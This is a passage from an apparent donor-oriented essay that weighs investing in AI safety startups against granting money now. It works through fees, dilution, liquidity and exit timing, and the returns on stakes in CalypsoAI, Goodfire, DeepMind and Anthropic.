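The averages of 2x to 2.6x are before fund charges. Venture funds commonly take about 2% of the money each year, plus 20% of the profits (carry). Over ten years, the yearly fee takes 20 cents of each dollar, leaving 80 cents to invest. At the Norwegian average of 2.38x, that becomes $1.90. The fund keeps 20% of the 90-cent profit, so the donor receives $1.72, or 1.72x. After the same charges, Levine's 2.06x becomes 1.52x.

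Fees can therefore decide whether investing beats a grant. If a later dollar loses 5% of its value each year, a donor who expects no safety benefit from the company needs a return of 1.8x after seven years to match a grant now. The average Norwegian investment exceeds that if the donor buys the shares directly, but not through a fund with these fees. The 1.52x return is also lower than an index fund's.

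A donor who invests in single deals through AngelList usually avoids the yearly fee but pays 20% of the profit on each successful deal, with no deduction for losses on the others. On the Norwegian distribution, this reduces the average return from 2.38x to 1.99x. If the platform subtracted losses before taking its share, the average return would be 2.10x.

### Dilution and who gets paid first

Early investors earn a smaller multiple than the growth in a company's valuation because later funding rounds dilute their stake. Walker finds in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes* that about 6% of startups were at some point worth 50 times their seed valuation. An investor who bought in the seed round would own 28% less of the company after a median Series A and Series B, so their stake would be worth 36 times what they paid, and less after further rounds. Some of those companies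 will also have fallen in value before anyone could sell.

A liquidation preference, which is later investors' right to take their money out of a sale first, can reduce the return further. The median company described earlier raised $4.1 million in its seed round, about $14.4 million in its Series A and $22.9 million in its Series B. Suppose it sells for $30 million. If all shareholders were paid in proportion to their shares, the investor who put $100,000 into the seed round would receive $89,000. If investors in every round have an equal right to their money back, the $30 million covers 72% of what they put in, and the seed investor gets $72,000. If the latest investors are paid first, Series B investors take $22.9 million, Series A investors take the rest, and the seed investor gets nothing.

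Other terms can leave even less. In its *Venture Beacon* for the first quarter of 2026, the law firm Fenwick lists several that favour investors. Holders of participating preferred shares get their money back first and then also share in what is left. A preference above 1x entitles them to more than they paid in, and cumulative dividends increase the amount they are owed each year.

Liquidation preferences reduce other shareholders' payouts most when a company sells for a low price. In a very successful sale or listing, investors normally get more by giving up the preference and taking their share of the total. Preferences therefore have a limited effect on the average return, which comes mostly from the winners. In the Norwegian distribution, investments that returned some money but no more than they cost contribute only 0.20 of the 2.38x mean, so the mean would fall by 8% if they had all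 returned nothing. Dilution and carry reduce the return on the winners too. The Norwegian figures compare what investors paid with what they received, so they already include dilution and preferences. A donor who uses them should subtract only fees and tax.

### Do investments with a social purpose return less?

Impact funds aim for both a profit and a social benefit, so they are the closest large comparison group for investors in AI safety companies. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) found that impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than traditional venture funds. From investors' choices of funds, the study also estimated that they knowingly gave up 2.5 to 3.7 points of return for the social benefit.

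Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2024), in *The risk and return of impact investing funds*, reached a more favourable conclusion by taking risk into account. Impact funds rose and fell less with the stock market than comparable private funds, and investors usually accept lower returns in exchange for less market risk. After adjusting for this risk, impact funds still did worse than listed shares but about as well as ordinary venture capital, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024). The study had cash-flow data for 94 funds, a small sample for returns that vary so much.

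The two results measure different things. A donor who wants to know how much money will be left to give needs the return before adjusting for risk, so the gap Barber and colleagues found still matters. The lower market risk helps somewhat if safety organisations are short of money when share prices fall.

A gap of 4.7 percentage points would reduce a return of 14% a year to 9.3%, and the multiple after seven years from 2.5x to 1.9x. If a later dollar loses 5% of its value each year and 80% of the proceeds go to safety work, each dollar invested would fund later grants worth $1.04 instead of $1.40. To make up the difference, each dollar invested in the company would have to do 36 cents' worth more good than a dollar invested in an ordinary startup.

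The gap may be smaller for AI safety companies whose customers pay for protection they need anyway. For example, a bank buys software to stop attacks on its AI systems out of self-interest, and that software can be both useful for safety and very profitable. A company that mainly benefits people other than its customers will find it harder to charge for that benefit, so its investors should expect returns closer to those of impact funds.

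## How long is the money locked up, and can it be released early?

The seven-year wait in the earlier examples falls between the median times to the two usual kinds of exit, a sale and a stock market listing. American startups sold in 2025 had raised their first venture round a median of 5.1 years earlier, according to the venture capital trade group's yearbook (NVCA 2026). That median has hardly changed since 2017. For startups that listed, the median was 7.85 years, the longest on record.

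A seed investor may wait longer than that for a listing. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) puts the median age of technology companies that listed in 2025 at 12 years from founding, compared with four in 1999. NVCA's median company is 2.4 years old at its seed round, so a seed investor in a company that lists at 12 has waited more than nine years. The wait is similar for unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion. *The VC Convergence Era* (Huang, 2026) gives a median of 9.2 years for unicorns worldwide that exited in 2025, up from 6.1 in 2016.

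These medians leave out every company that has not exited yet. NVCA (2026) counted 18 listings in its update for the third quarter of 2026, compared with 992 unicorns worth a combined $5.7 trillion on paper. Many of these companies stay private because private investors keep offering them money. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) estimates a 39% chance that Databricks, a data and AI company valued at $134 billion, will list within three years. It estimates a 27% chance for Cognition, which makes AI coding tools.

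Even after a company lists, lock-ups stop early investors from selling immediately, and the price can fall before they are allowed to sell. PitchBook-NVCA found that only three of the ten largest American technology listings gained value in their first year. The ten exclude SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras, which both listed in 2026.

### Good returns tend to come late

Investments that end quickly are more likely to have lost money. The blog Reaction Wheel (2013) sorted the exits in Wiltbank and Boeker's angel survey by how long the investors had held their shares. Of the 159 investments held for two years or less, 62% lost money, compared with 52% in the whole survey, and 4% returned 8x or more. But 35 of the 159 returned between 2x and 4x after about a year.

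*IPOs, trade sales and liquidations* (Giot and Schwienbacher, 2003) followed about 6,000 venture-backed firms and found that a firm's chance of listing rises with time at first and then reaches a plateau. A few years without a listing are therefore no reason to give up on a startup, but beyond some point waiting longer stops improving the odds.

Failures can take a long time too. NVCA cites 2025 closure figures from SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down. Companies that failed after a Series A were seven years old on average, and those that had raised a Series B or later were close to ten. A seed investor in such a company would typically have waited four and a half to seven years to learn that the money was gone.

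The order in which returns arrive affects how much good they do. If the best 5% of investments in the Norwegian distribution from the previous section take ten years to pay out and the rest take five, the average investment pays out after 5.25 years. But the average dollar of proceeds arrives after 8.4 years, because the best 5% produce $1.63 of the $2.38 returned per dollar invested.

If each year of delay makes a granted dollar worth 5% less and 80% of the proceeds go to safety work, the later grants are worth $1.25 per dollar invested. A donor who assumed that all the money arrived after the average holding period of 5.25 years would estimate $1.45, which is 17% too high. If the yearly loss is 20%, the grants are worth $0.34, but the same assumption gives $0.59, which is 75% too high. Someone who expects safety money to lose value quickly should therefore estimate when the successful investments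 will pay out and give little weight to the average holding period.

### How slowly venture funds return cash

Investing through a fund does not shorten the wait. *Fund Benchmarks* (Othman, 2026) covers funds that use AngelList. By July 2026, the median fund from 2019 had paid back 15 cents for each dollar invested, and the median fund from 2017 had paid back 34 cents. Including the shares they still hold, the 2017 funds' median value peaked at nearly 4 times the money invested in early 2022 and has since fallen by about a quarter. Donors and other investors in those funds could do little about the fall, because the fund manager decides when to sell.

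Carta has similar figures for the first quarter of 2026. Fewer than 20% of the funds from 2017 and 2018 had returned all the money their investors put in, and the median fund from 2019 or 2020 had returned almost nothing. Part of the delay is because funds invest gradually, so a fund's age overstates how long it has held its shares. Funds raised in 2025, for example, had invested only about 35% of their money by that quarter.

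More funds have begun to pay out. Carta's *Q3 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports that 42% of funds from 2020 had returned some cash, up from 28% a year earlier. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* reports that about a third of the 2021 funds had done so by the end of 2025, as had just under a quarter of those from 2022 and 2023. These figures include funds that have returned only a few cents on the dollar.

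NVCA measures the cash that funds at least five years old pay out as a percentage of the value of their holdings. This rate was 12.0% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a long-run average of 17.8% and a peak of 32.2% in early 2021. The current low rate has coincided with record private valuations, so a donor can't count on a boom in share prices to bring the cash sooner.

### Selling to another private buyer

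An investor who wants cash before the exit can try to sell the shares to someone else (a secondary sale). Private companies usually restrict these sales. The investor may need the board's consent, and a company can refuse to recognise a sale that breaks its rules. Many companies also have a right of first refusal, which means that once the seller has agreed a price with a buyer, the company has a set period to buy the shares itself on the same terms. If it declines, its other investors may have the same right.

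The seller gets the agreed price whoever ends up buying. The harm comes before any price is agreed, because outside buyers have less reason to study a company and make an offer if someone can take the deal from them at the last moment. A donor who invested through a fund or an AngelList deal may also need the manager's permission to sell, because they own a share of the vehicle that holds the stock.

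Buyers also have good reasons to offer less than the price in the latest funding round. NVCA reports that two-thirds of the unicorns that went public in 2025 listed below their last private valuation, with a median ratio of listing valuation to private valuation of 0.9. It also cites a 2020 study by Gornall and Strebulaev, which found that headline valuations overstate fair value by about 50% because they don't account for the weaker rights of older shares.

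The discount a donor should accept to sell a stake early depends on how quickly a dollar granted later loses value compared with one granted now. Suppose the exit is four years away and the donor expects the stake to grow 10% a year until then. If a later dollar loses 20% of its value each year, each dollar of stake held until the exit will do as much good as $0.60 granted now, so the donor should accept any discount smaller than 40%. If the yearly loss is only 5%, it will do as much good as $1.19 granted now, and the donor should refuse to sell early even at full price.

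Most startup investors never get the chance to sell early, because nobody offers to buy their shares. Investors traded about $106 billion of venture stakes in secondary deals in 2025, roughly equal to the value of that year's listings. But on Hiive, a marketplace for private shares, the 20 most popular startups accounted for 86% of trading by value in the last quarter of the year. A donor with Anthropic shares may find many buyers if the company allows a sale, while a donor with 0.4% of a small firm that tests AI systems probably has to wait.

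### Company-run tender offers

Some large private companies organise share sales themselves through tender offers, in which the company or investors it has chosen offer to buy shares at a fixed price for a limited time. The company decides who may sell and how much, so its transfer restrictions don't block these sales. NVCA describes tender offers as routine for the most valuable startups and mentions a $2.6 billion offer at SpaceX (at an $800 billion valuation) and a $6.6 billion offer at OpenAI (at a $500 billion valuation).

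Anthropic planned a similar deal for its staff in 2025. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* gives the terms, citing the news site The Information. Current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. Anthropic would buy the shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion, the same as in its funding round that March, and expected to spend several hundred million dollars.

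Under these terms, someone with $5 million of shares could sell $1 million. Holdings above $10 million hit the cap, so an early employee with $50 million could sell only 4%. Staff who wanted to fund safety work immediately could give a substantial sum, but the largest holders had to keep nearly all their shares.

According to The Decoder, the offer was open only to staff, so it gave outside investors no cash. It also did little to raise the value of their shares. If Anthropic spent $300 million, it would retire about 0.5% of its shares and everyone else's percentage would rise slightly, but the company would have $300 million less in cash. Outsiders also learned little from the price, because the March round had already set it.

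Selling early can be very expensive if the company keeps growing. PitchBook-NVCA reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 15.7 times the buyback valuation. Shares that an employee sold for $2 million in 2025 would therefore have been worth up to $31 million on paper, before accounting for dilution. To justify the sale in hindsight, a dollar granted in 2025 would have to do up to 15 times as much good as a dollar granted after a later sale. Nobody knew in 2025 how much the company would grow, and selling early would have been the better choice at a company that later collapsed.

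### Borrowing to give now

Instead of selling, a holder can borrow money with the shares as security and repay the loan after the exit. Lenders generally lend only part of the shares' estimated value, because private shares are hard to price and sell. The company may also restrict using its shares as security, so the borrower may need its consent. Few lenders would accept shares in a single seed-stage startup as security on any terms.

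A donor can grant the money from such a loan today and repay it from proceeds they would otherwise have donated later. The lender could also be another donor or a foundation that wants the safety work to happen sooner and charges less than a commercial lender would.

A donor whose shares are worth $500,000 on paper could borrow $100,000 at 12% a year and grant it to a safety organisation now. After five years they would owe $176,000, money they could otherwise have granted then. Borrowing does more good only if a dollar granted in year five does less good than 57 cents granted today, which means the good a dollar does has to fall by more than 10.7% a year on average.

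If the shares collapse, the safety organisation keeps the grant, and either the donor or the lender bears the loss, depending on the type of loan. With an ordinary (recourse) loan, the donor still owes $176,000 and must repay it from their salary, savings or other money set aside for giving. With a non-recourse loan, the lender can take the shares but has no further claim on the donor. The lender charges more for accepting this risk. If it expects the shares to become worthless 30% of the time, it needs about $252,000 when they succeed to earn the same 12% a year on average. A donor who could not comfortably repay a recourse loan from other assets should not take one.

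### Donor swaps

In a donor swap, two people with different priorities trade the timing of their gifts. One holds illiquid shares and wants to fund AI safety now, while the other has cash they planned to give to another cause, such as malaria prevention. The second donor gives $100,000 to a safety organisation the shareholder chooses, and the shareholder promises to support malaria prevention after the exit. The swap doesn't transfer any shares, so it normally needs neither a lender nor the company's consent.

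The second donor should ask for more than $100,000 in return. If they had put the money in an index fund at 7% a year, they would have about $140,000 for malaria prevention after five years. If there is a 30% chance that the shares become worthless, the promised gift has to be about $200,000 to be worth the same on average. They should ask for even more if malaria grants are becoming less effective over time.

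If the shares collapse, the safety organisation again keeps its money, but the malaria charity gets nothing unless the shareholder can pay from other funds. Without that payment, the second donor's $100,000 does nothing for the cause they cared about most.

| How the shareholder funds $100,000 of safety work now | If the shares succeed after five years | If the shares become worthless |
|---|---|---|
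| Recourse loan at 12% | Repays $176,000 | Still owes $176,000 |
| Non-recourse loan | Repays about $252,000 | The lender loses its money |
| Donor swap | Gives about $200,000 to the other donor's cause | The other donor's cause gets nothing |

A swap also depends on trust, because a promise to give to charity years from now may be hard to enforce and people's priorities change. The shareholder can reduce this risk by committing some of the shares to a donor-advised fund, if the company permits the transfer. The other donor would still bear the risk of a fall in the share price.

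The swap brings new money to AI safety only if the second donor would not have funded it anyway. It also works less well as insurance when many donors do it at once. If dozens have promised gifts backed by AI shares and those shares crash together, the charities waiting for the money will all lose it in the same year.

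## How have investors in AI safety startups fared so far?

Between September 2024 and the end of 2025, larger technology companies bought at least seven startups that sell security for AI systems. Some of the early investors have probably made several times their money. But most of these startups help businesses prevent data leaks and attacks, so these acquisitions are weak evidence about companies that try to prevent a catastrophe. Goodfire does have that aim, but its latest valuation, from a funding round in February 2026, gives its investors no cash to donate.

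| Company | Earlier history | Latest event | Price or valuation | Cash or paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco bought a stake around 2022 | Sale to Cisco, September 2024 | Undisclosed | Sale, amount unknown |
| Protect AI | Not given | Sale to Palo Alto Networks, July 2025 | $650–700 million (press estimate) | Sale |
| Prompt Security | Raised under $30 million | Sale to SentinelOne, 2025 | $250–300 million (press estimate) | Sale, for cash and shares |
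| CalypsoAI | Started in 2018, raised $43.2 million | Sale to F5, September 2025 | $180 million announced, $145.2 million in cash at closing | Sale, mostly for cash |
| Lakera | Started in 2021 | Sale to Check Point, late 2025 | About $190 million net cash (press estimate $300 million) | Sale |
| Goodfire | First funding in August 2024, raised at least $207 million | Funding round, February 2026 | $1.25 billion | Paper |

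In the other two sales, Cato Networks bought Aim and Tenable bought Apex, according to CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*.

Seven sales are too few to estimate an average return, and the list includes only startups that found a buyer. Failures are harder to find than sales because companies that run out of money often close without any announcement. Even a sale can lose investors money. Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024, according to Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reports that Cisco did not disclose the price, so the seed investors may have done very well or lost money.

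### How much of the price reaches investors

Announced prices and press estimates can be well above the cash a buyer pays. In September 2025, F5 announced it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, mainly in cash. F5 paid $145.2 million in cash when the sale closed two weeks later, 19% less than the announced figure. Buyers often set aside part of the price for employees who agree to stay, and outside investors receive none of that money.

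The gap was wider for Lakera. CTech and Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera* both estimated the price at $300 million, but Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. A net cash figure normally subtracts the acquired company's cash and excludes any payment in shares, so Lakera's owners may have received more than $190 million. Someone who valued a Lakera stake from the news reports could still have overestimated it considerably.

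Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI* repeats an earlier price estimate of $650–700 million. If that estimate exceeded the cash price by the same proportion as the estimate for Lakera did, Palo Alto Networks paid between $410 million and $445 million in cash.

Investors may also receive part of the payment late when a startup is acquired. SentinelOne issued about 1.56 million of its own shares as part of the price for Prompt Security, and held back some of the cash and shares to cover any compensation that certain sellers might owe it (*SentinelOne announces acquisitions of Prompt Security and Observo with equity issuance*). An investor whose payment is partly held back can't grant that part until it is released, and may lose some of it.

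### What a seed investor in CalypsoAI could have received

Investors' returns can be estimated best for CalypsoAI, because both the cash price and the total raised are public. SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025) reports that the company raised $43.2 million over three rounds. These included a Series A in 2020 and a $23 million round in 2023, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*. The first two rounds therefore raised about $20 million.

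Suppose a donor put $100,000 into the seed round in early 2019. The estimate requires assumptions about the valuation at that round and the dilution afterwards. The figures below assume that the company gave up a quarter of its shares in the Series A, another quarter in 2023 and about 11% to staff, which together halve the donor's percentage stake.

This is more dilution than Walker's median company had. But if the $23 million raised in 2023 had bought only 12% of CalypsoAI, the median for a Series B, the company would have been worth $192 million that year, more than F5 later agreed to pay. That valuation would fit poorly with SiliconANGLE's description of the sale as a strong return for investors.

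| Assumed seed valuation | Stake at purchase | Stake at sale | Share of $145.2 million | Share of $180 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2.0% | 1.0% | $1.45 million (14.5x) | $1.8 million (18x) |
| $10 million | 1.0% | 0.5% | $726,000 (7.3x) | $900,000 (9x) |
| $20 million | 0.5% | 0.25% | $363,000 (3.6x) | $450,000 (4.5x) |
| $24.3 million (today's median) | 0.41% | 0.21% | $299,000 (3.0x) | $370,000 (3.7x) |

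The column for $145.2 million is the safer guide, since there is no evidence that investors shared in the rest. These figures are before tax and fund fees. They also assume that liquidation preferences made no difference. That is reasonable at this price because the 2023 investors would have owned a quarter of the company, worth $36.3 million, so they had no reason to ask for their $23 million back instead.

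At a seed valuation of $10 million, the donor would have earned 7.3x in about six and a half years, or roughly 36% a year. The true multiple could easily be lower, because the company raised $20 million in its first two rounds. The seed round may therefore have been large, and a large seed round usually means a higher valuation.

Later investors did much worse. Under the same assumptions, the 2023 investors received about 1.6x after two years. If outside investors owned half of CalypsoAI when F5 bought it, they received about 1.7x on average across all the money they had put in. Prompt Security's investors may have done better. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cites a report that the sale price was more than ten times what the company had raised, so if investors owned half of it, they would have received more than 5x on average.

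### How many failures a sale like this can pay for

A donor in 2019 could not have known that CalypsoAI would find a buyer, so the return on CalypsoAI has to cover the losses on companies that did not. If a grant loses 5% of its value for each year it is delayed and 80% of the proceeds go to safety work, a 7.3x return after six and a half years is worth $4.16 in grants made at the start for each dollar invested. If every other investment returned nothing and did nothing for safety, 24% of the donor's companies would have to do as well as CalypsoAI for the portfolio to match grants made at the start. At a seed valuation of $20 million, the required share would be 48%.

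Those are high success rates, since only about one investment in 20 in the Norwegian tax records returned more than 8.4x. The calculation is somewhat too harsh, because a few of the other companies would return part of the money and one might do far better than CalypsoAI.

The average return depends heavily on how many startups failed, which is unknown. If all seven startups returned 7.3x to their seed investors and the other 23 companies in a field of 30 returned nothing, the average return was 1.7x. In a field of 100, it was 0.5x. Under the assumptions above, seed investing could have matched early grants only if the field contained no more than 29 companies.

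### Companies that aim to prevent a catastrophe

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers, based on what happens inside them. If researchers could work this out reliably, they might be able to tell whether a model is deceiving them. When Goodfire announced its $7 million seed round in 2024, it named reducing catastrophic risks as one of its aims. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit.

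Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised a $50 million Series A from investors that included Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026, it raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

If the seed round sold 20% of the company, it valued Goodfire at $35 million. If the Series A then sold another 20%, and the $1.25 billion valuation includes the $150 million of new money, a seed investor would still hold about 70% of their original percentage stake. A $100,000 seed investment would be worth $2.5 million on paper, or 25x in a year and a half. This is more than three times the CalypsoAI estimate.

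But a seed investor in Goodfire could still lose money at a sale price that would have been a success at CalypsoAI. Goodfire has raised at least $207 million, and its investors probably have the usual right to get their money back first. A sale at $180 million, the price F5 announced for CalypsoAI, would not cover what they put in. The seed investor would get $87,000 if all investors had equal rights, and nothing if the latest investors were repaid first. Under the $10 million assumption, a seed investor in CalypsoAI would get up to $900,000 at the same price.

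The valuation is also weak evidence that customers will pay to reduce catastrophic risk. Goodfire sells tools for finding faults in AI models, controlling their behaviour and improving their performance. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, has used these tools to learn biology from an AI model trained on DNA. Investors could value Goodfire at $1.25 billion because it helps other companies build better models, without expecting any revenue from safety.

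Apollo Research, Irregular and Gray Swan also work closer to catastrophic risk than most security vendors do, since they test advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour or weaknesses. Most of the companies that larger firms have bought work further from it. Prompt Security protects workplaces from risky AI applications, and Robust Intelligence protects AI models and the data they use. There is some overlap, because CalypsoAI and Protect AI offer red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and Lakera secures AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. A tool that stops a criminal from taking over a company's AI agent might also help contain an agent that misbehaves on its own. But customers bought these products to solve problems they already had, so a good return on them does not show that anyone will pay to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

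A sale can also end the work that the donor wanted to support. Lakera's staff will presumably keep doing similar work, because its Zurich office is becoming Check Point's global research centre for AI security. But the highest bidder for a small company that studies how advanced models deceive people might want its researchers for something else. The donor would then have more money to give, but the field would lose an organisation the donor had helped to build.

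### Reasons to expect higher returns

Demand for safety tools should grow as businesses use AI for more important work. A firm that lets an AI agent read its customer records and send payments has much more to lose than one that uses a chatbot to draft emails. CalypsoAI's customers included the software company Palantir and several of the largest American companies. Laws requiring outside testing could create many more customers, including for products that businesses would not otherwise buy.

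Vendors also point to surveys. Cisco reports that 95% of respondents to its own 2024 survey expected AI to have a significant effect on computer infrastructure and security. In its seed announcement, Goodfire cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had seen AI cause at least one harmful result. Both companies have products to sell, and the surveys measure concern, which may not turn into spending.

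Fast growth raises an investor's return only if the share price does not already reflect it. CalypsoAI's seed investors bought well before the boom in generative AI, when few people expected businesses to need protection for chatbots. Someone who invests in a similar company now pays a price set by investors who have seen that boom and the sales that followed, so the donor needs a reason to think those investors are still too pessimistic.

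Donors who know AI safety well might have such a reason. If they correctly expect AI to advance faster than most investors expect, they may see the need for a product earlier. They may also recognise a strong research team before it has any customers. Goodfire's chief scientist, for example, founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, and people in that field would have known his research years before Goodfire existed.

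Large security companies have also bought young AI security firms. Lakera had 70 employees and was about four years old when Check Point bought it, so its first investors waited less than the median time for a startup sale. If money for AI safety does 20% less good with each year of delay, $100,000 that arrives after four years does as much good as about $175,000 after six and a half.

### Reasons to expect lower returns

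The sales so far may be too small to produce the huge gains that average startup returns depend on. Even if Protect AI did sell for $700 million, a sale of that size would return only 14.4x to an investor who bought at today's median seed valuation and then lost half their percentage to dilution. A 50x return would require a sale price of about $2.4 billion.

If no AI security startup returned more than 14.4x but they otherwise did as well as the Norwegian companies, the average return would fall from 2.38x to at most 1.47x, less than the index fund's 1.6x. The 14.4x ceiling may be too low, because the companies that sell first are often not the ones that become most valuable, and Goodfire is already valued at more than $700 million. But an investor who expects normal startup returns from this field is assuming it will produce much larger exits than those in the table.

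F5's purchase also suggests that CalypsoAI's own business was small. F5 said the deal would not materially affect its revenue. In its accounts, F5 assigned $16.9 million of the $145.2 million to CalypsoAI's technology and gave no separate value to its customer relationships. Most of the rest was goodwill, which here mainly reflects what F5 hopes to gain by combining the two businesses. A startup in this position depends on finding a buyer, because its own sales may never justify the price its investors paid.

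The number of buyers is limited, and each one that buys a startup then competes with the remaining startups. Palo Alto Networks planned to add Protect AI's technology to its AI security product, and Check Point wants Lakera to help it offer a complete set of AI security tools. Many businesses already buy other security software from these companies, so they may buy the AI tools in the same package instead of paying a startup separately.

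Companies that work on catastrophic risk have another problem, because their most natural customers are the few laboratories that build the most advanced models. Suppose Goodfire needed $125 million in annual revenue to justify its valuation, and ten laboratories supplied all of it. Each would have to pay $12.5 million a year, enough to employ 25 researchers at $500,000 each. A laboratory might prefer to hire those researchers, who could work directly on its secret models.

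Laboratories may build their own interpretability tools instead of buying them, and some, including DeepMind, already have interpretability teams. But Anthropic, which also studies interpretability, invested in Goodfire, and Goodfire planned to use part of its Series A for joint work with developers of advanced models. An outside company can also study models from several laboratories and sell what it learns to all of them. The risk that laboratories will build their own tools is probably greater for interpretability software than for outside evaluations, because an independent tester has credibility that a laboratory lacks when it tests its own products.

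Safety-minded investors may see a worse selection of companies than commercial investors. A founder with several offers will often choose a well-known venture firm that can help find customers, and may approach safety-minded investors only after those firms have refused. The effect on returns could be large. Suppose that ten out of 100 safety startups will return 15x and the rest nothing, so the average is 1.5x. If commercial investors fund 30 startups, including six of the winners, they earn 3x. The other 70 include four winners and return 0.86x, so an investor who can choose only from those loses money on average.

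The venture firm Lightspeed invested in both CalypsoAI and Goodfire and led Goodfire's seed round, so a donor who backed only companies that commercial investors had refused would have missed both. Smaller investors also joined Goodfire's seed round, and a donor with useful expertise or contacts might be able to join a similar round, but the company would probably raise the same money without that donor.

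## What did the safety-motivated stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic return?

Goodfire's seed investors may have made 25 times their money on paper. Each dollar that Anthropic's first investors put in during 2021 was worth about $324 when the company listed in November 2026. Very little of that gain can have reached safety work yet, because no outside investor sold shares in the listing. Jaan Tallinn probably received a few million dollars in 2014 from an earlier stake in DeepMind.

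The table also covers Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

| Investor and company | Purchase | Multiple | Cash received | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, DeepMind | About 1%, in the Series B and C | Unknown | About $4–6.5 million in 2014, on press estimates of the price | Unknown |
| Tallinn, Anthropic | Led the $124 million Series A in 2021, own share unknown | 324x on paper | None from the listing | Unknown |
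| Moskovitz, Anthropic | Series A, amount unknown | 324x on paper | None from the listing | Moved shares worth about $500 million to a nonprofit vehicle |
| Macroscopic Ventures, Anthropic | Series A and B, amounts unknown | 324x and 74x on paper | None from the listing | About $30 million in grants in 2025, perhaps from other assets |
| FTX, Anthropic | $500 million, in the Series B in 2022 | 2.7x in cash | $1.34 billion in 2024 | Repaid creditors |

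### DeepMind

Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board. By his own account, his investment fund missed the company's first round, bought shares in the Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1% of the company, though people sometimes describe him as one of its first funders. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press estimates of the price ran from $400 million to about $650 million, so 1% would have brought in $4 million to $6.5 million before tax. Tallinn's account doesn't include what the fund paid, so the multiple it earned is unknown.

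The sum arrived when safety work had very little money, though it looks tiny next to the Anthropic stakes. Donors gave the field only about $9 million in 2017, three years after the sale. If a dollar does 20% less good with each year of delay, $5 million granted in 2014 does as much good as $91 million granted in 2027. If the decline is 5% a year, it does as much good as $9.7 million granted in 2027.

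It is hard to establish whether Tallinn granted the money he made from DeepMind. At around that time, he helped found two organisations that study threats to humanity, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. But he could have supported both with the fortune he already had from Skype.

### Anthropic's first round

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in May 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). The center later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures.

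Comparing share prices is the best way to work out their return. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on corporate filings, gives a Series A price of $2.5656 per share. Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), so the original price is equivalent to about 26 cents today. The listing price was $83, or 324 times as much. This multiple assumes that each Series A share became one ordinary share before the split, which is the ratio Forge's *Anthropic stock* shows for the later rounds.

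The next table follows $100,000 invested in the Series A, using the main share price in each round.

| Date | Event | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of the $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $0.26 | $100,000 |
| April 2022 | Series B | $1.12 | $438,000 |
| Early 2024 | Series D | $3.00 | $1.17 million |
| March 2025 | Series E | $5.61 | $2.19 million |
| September 2025 | Series F | $14.10 | $5.5 million |
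| February 2026 | Series G | $25.91 | $10.1 million |
| May 2026 | Series H | $58.90 | $23 million |
| November 2026 | Listing | $83.00 | $32.4 million |

More than 90% of the final value came after March 2025, nearly four years after the investors bought in. Anyone who judged the investment in 2022 or 2023 would have seen a paper gain of 4.4x.

Anthropic's total value rose much more than the value of a share. For its value at the Series A, *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* (NDTV Profit) cites PitchBook's estimate of $461 million, while *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (Äripäev, 2025) gives $623 million. Another report put it at $550 million before the new money, or $674 million after it. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing is between 2,200 and 3,300 times these estimates.

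No investor earned that much, because Anthropic kept issuing shares to new investors and staff. Series A investors bought between 18% and 27% of the company, depending on which valuation is right. At the listing, the same shares made up about 2.7%, counting stock options and similar awards. Dilution therefore reduced their percentage stake by 85% to 90%. The 324x multiple already accounts for this, so only tax and any fund fees still need to be subtracted.

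### How much Tallinn owns

Tallinn has not disclosed his stake, though he told Äripäev that several later rounds had diluted it considerably. NDTV Profit cites reports that he could gain tens of billions of dollars. That seems too high, because all the Series A shares were worth about $40 billion at the listing price. To hold $20 billion, he would have to have bought half the round and kept every share, or bought many more shares later.

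Forge lists him among the investors in the May 2023 Series C, but its list also includes FTX's venture arm, which had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

As a rough check, Äripäev's own rich list valued Tallinn's entire fortune at €474 million (about $510 million) in 2024, when Anthropic's shares were worth 11.7 times the Series A price. If that fortune had been entirely in Anthropic, he would have paid about $44 million in 2021 and owned about $14 billion at the listing. The newspaper guessed his wealth without knowing the size of his stake, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

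### The listing and the lock-up

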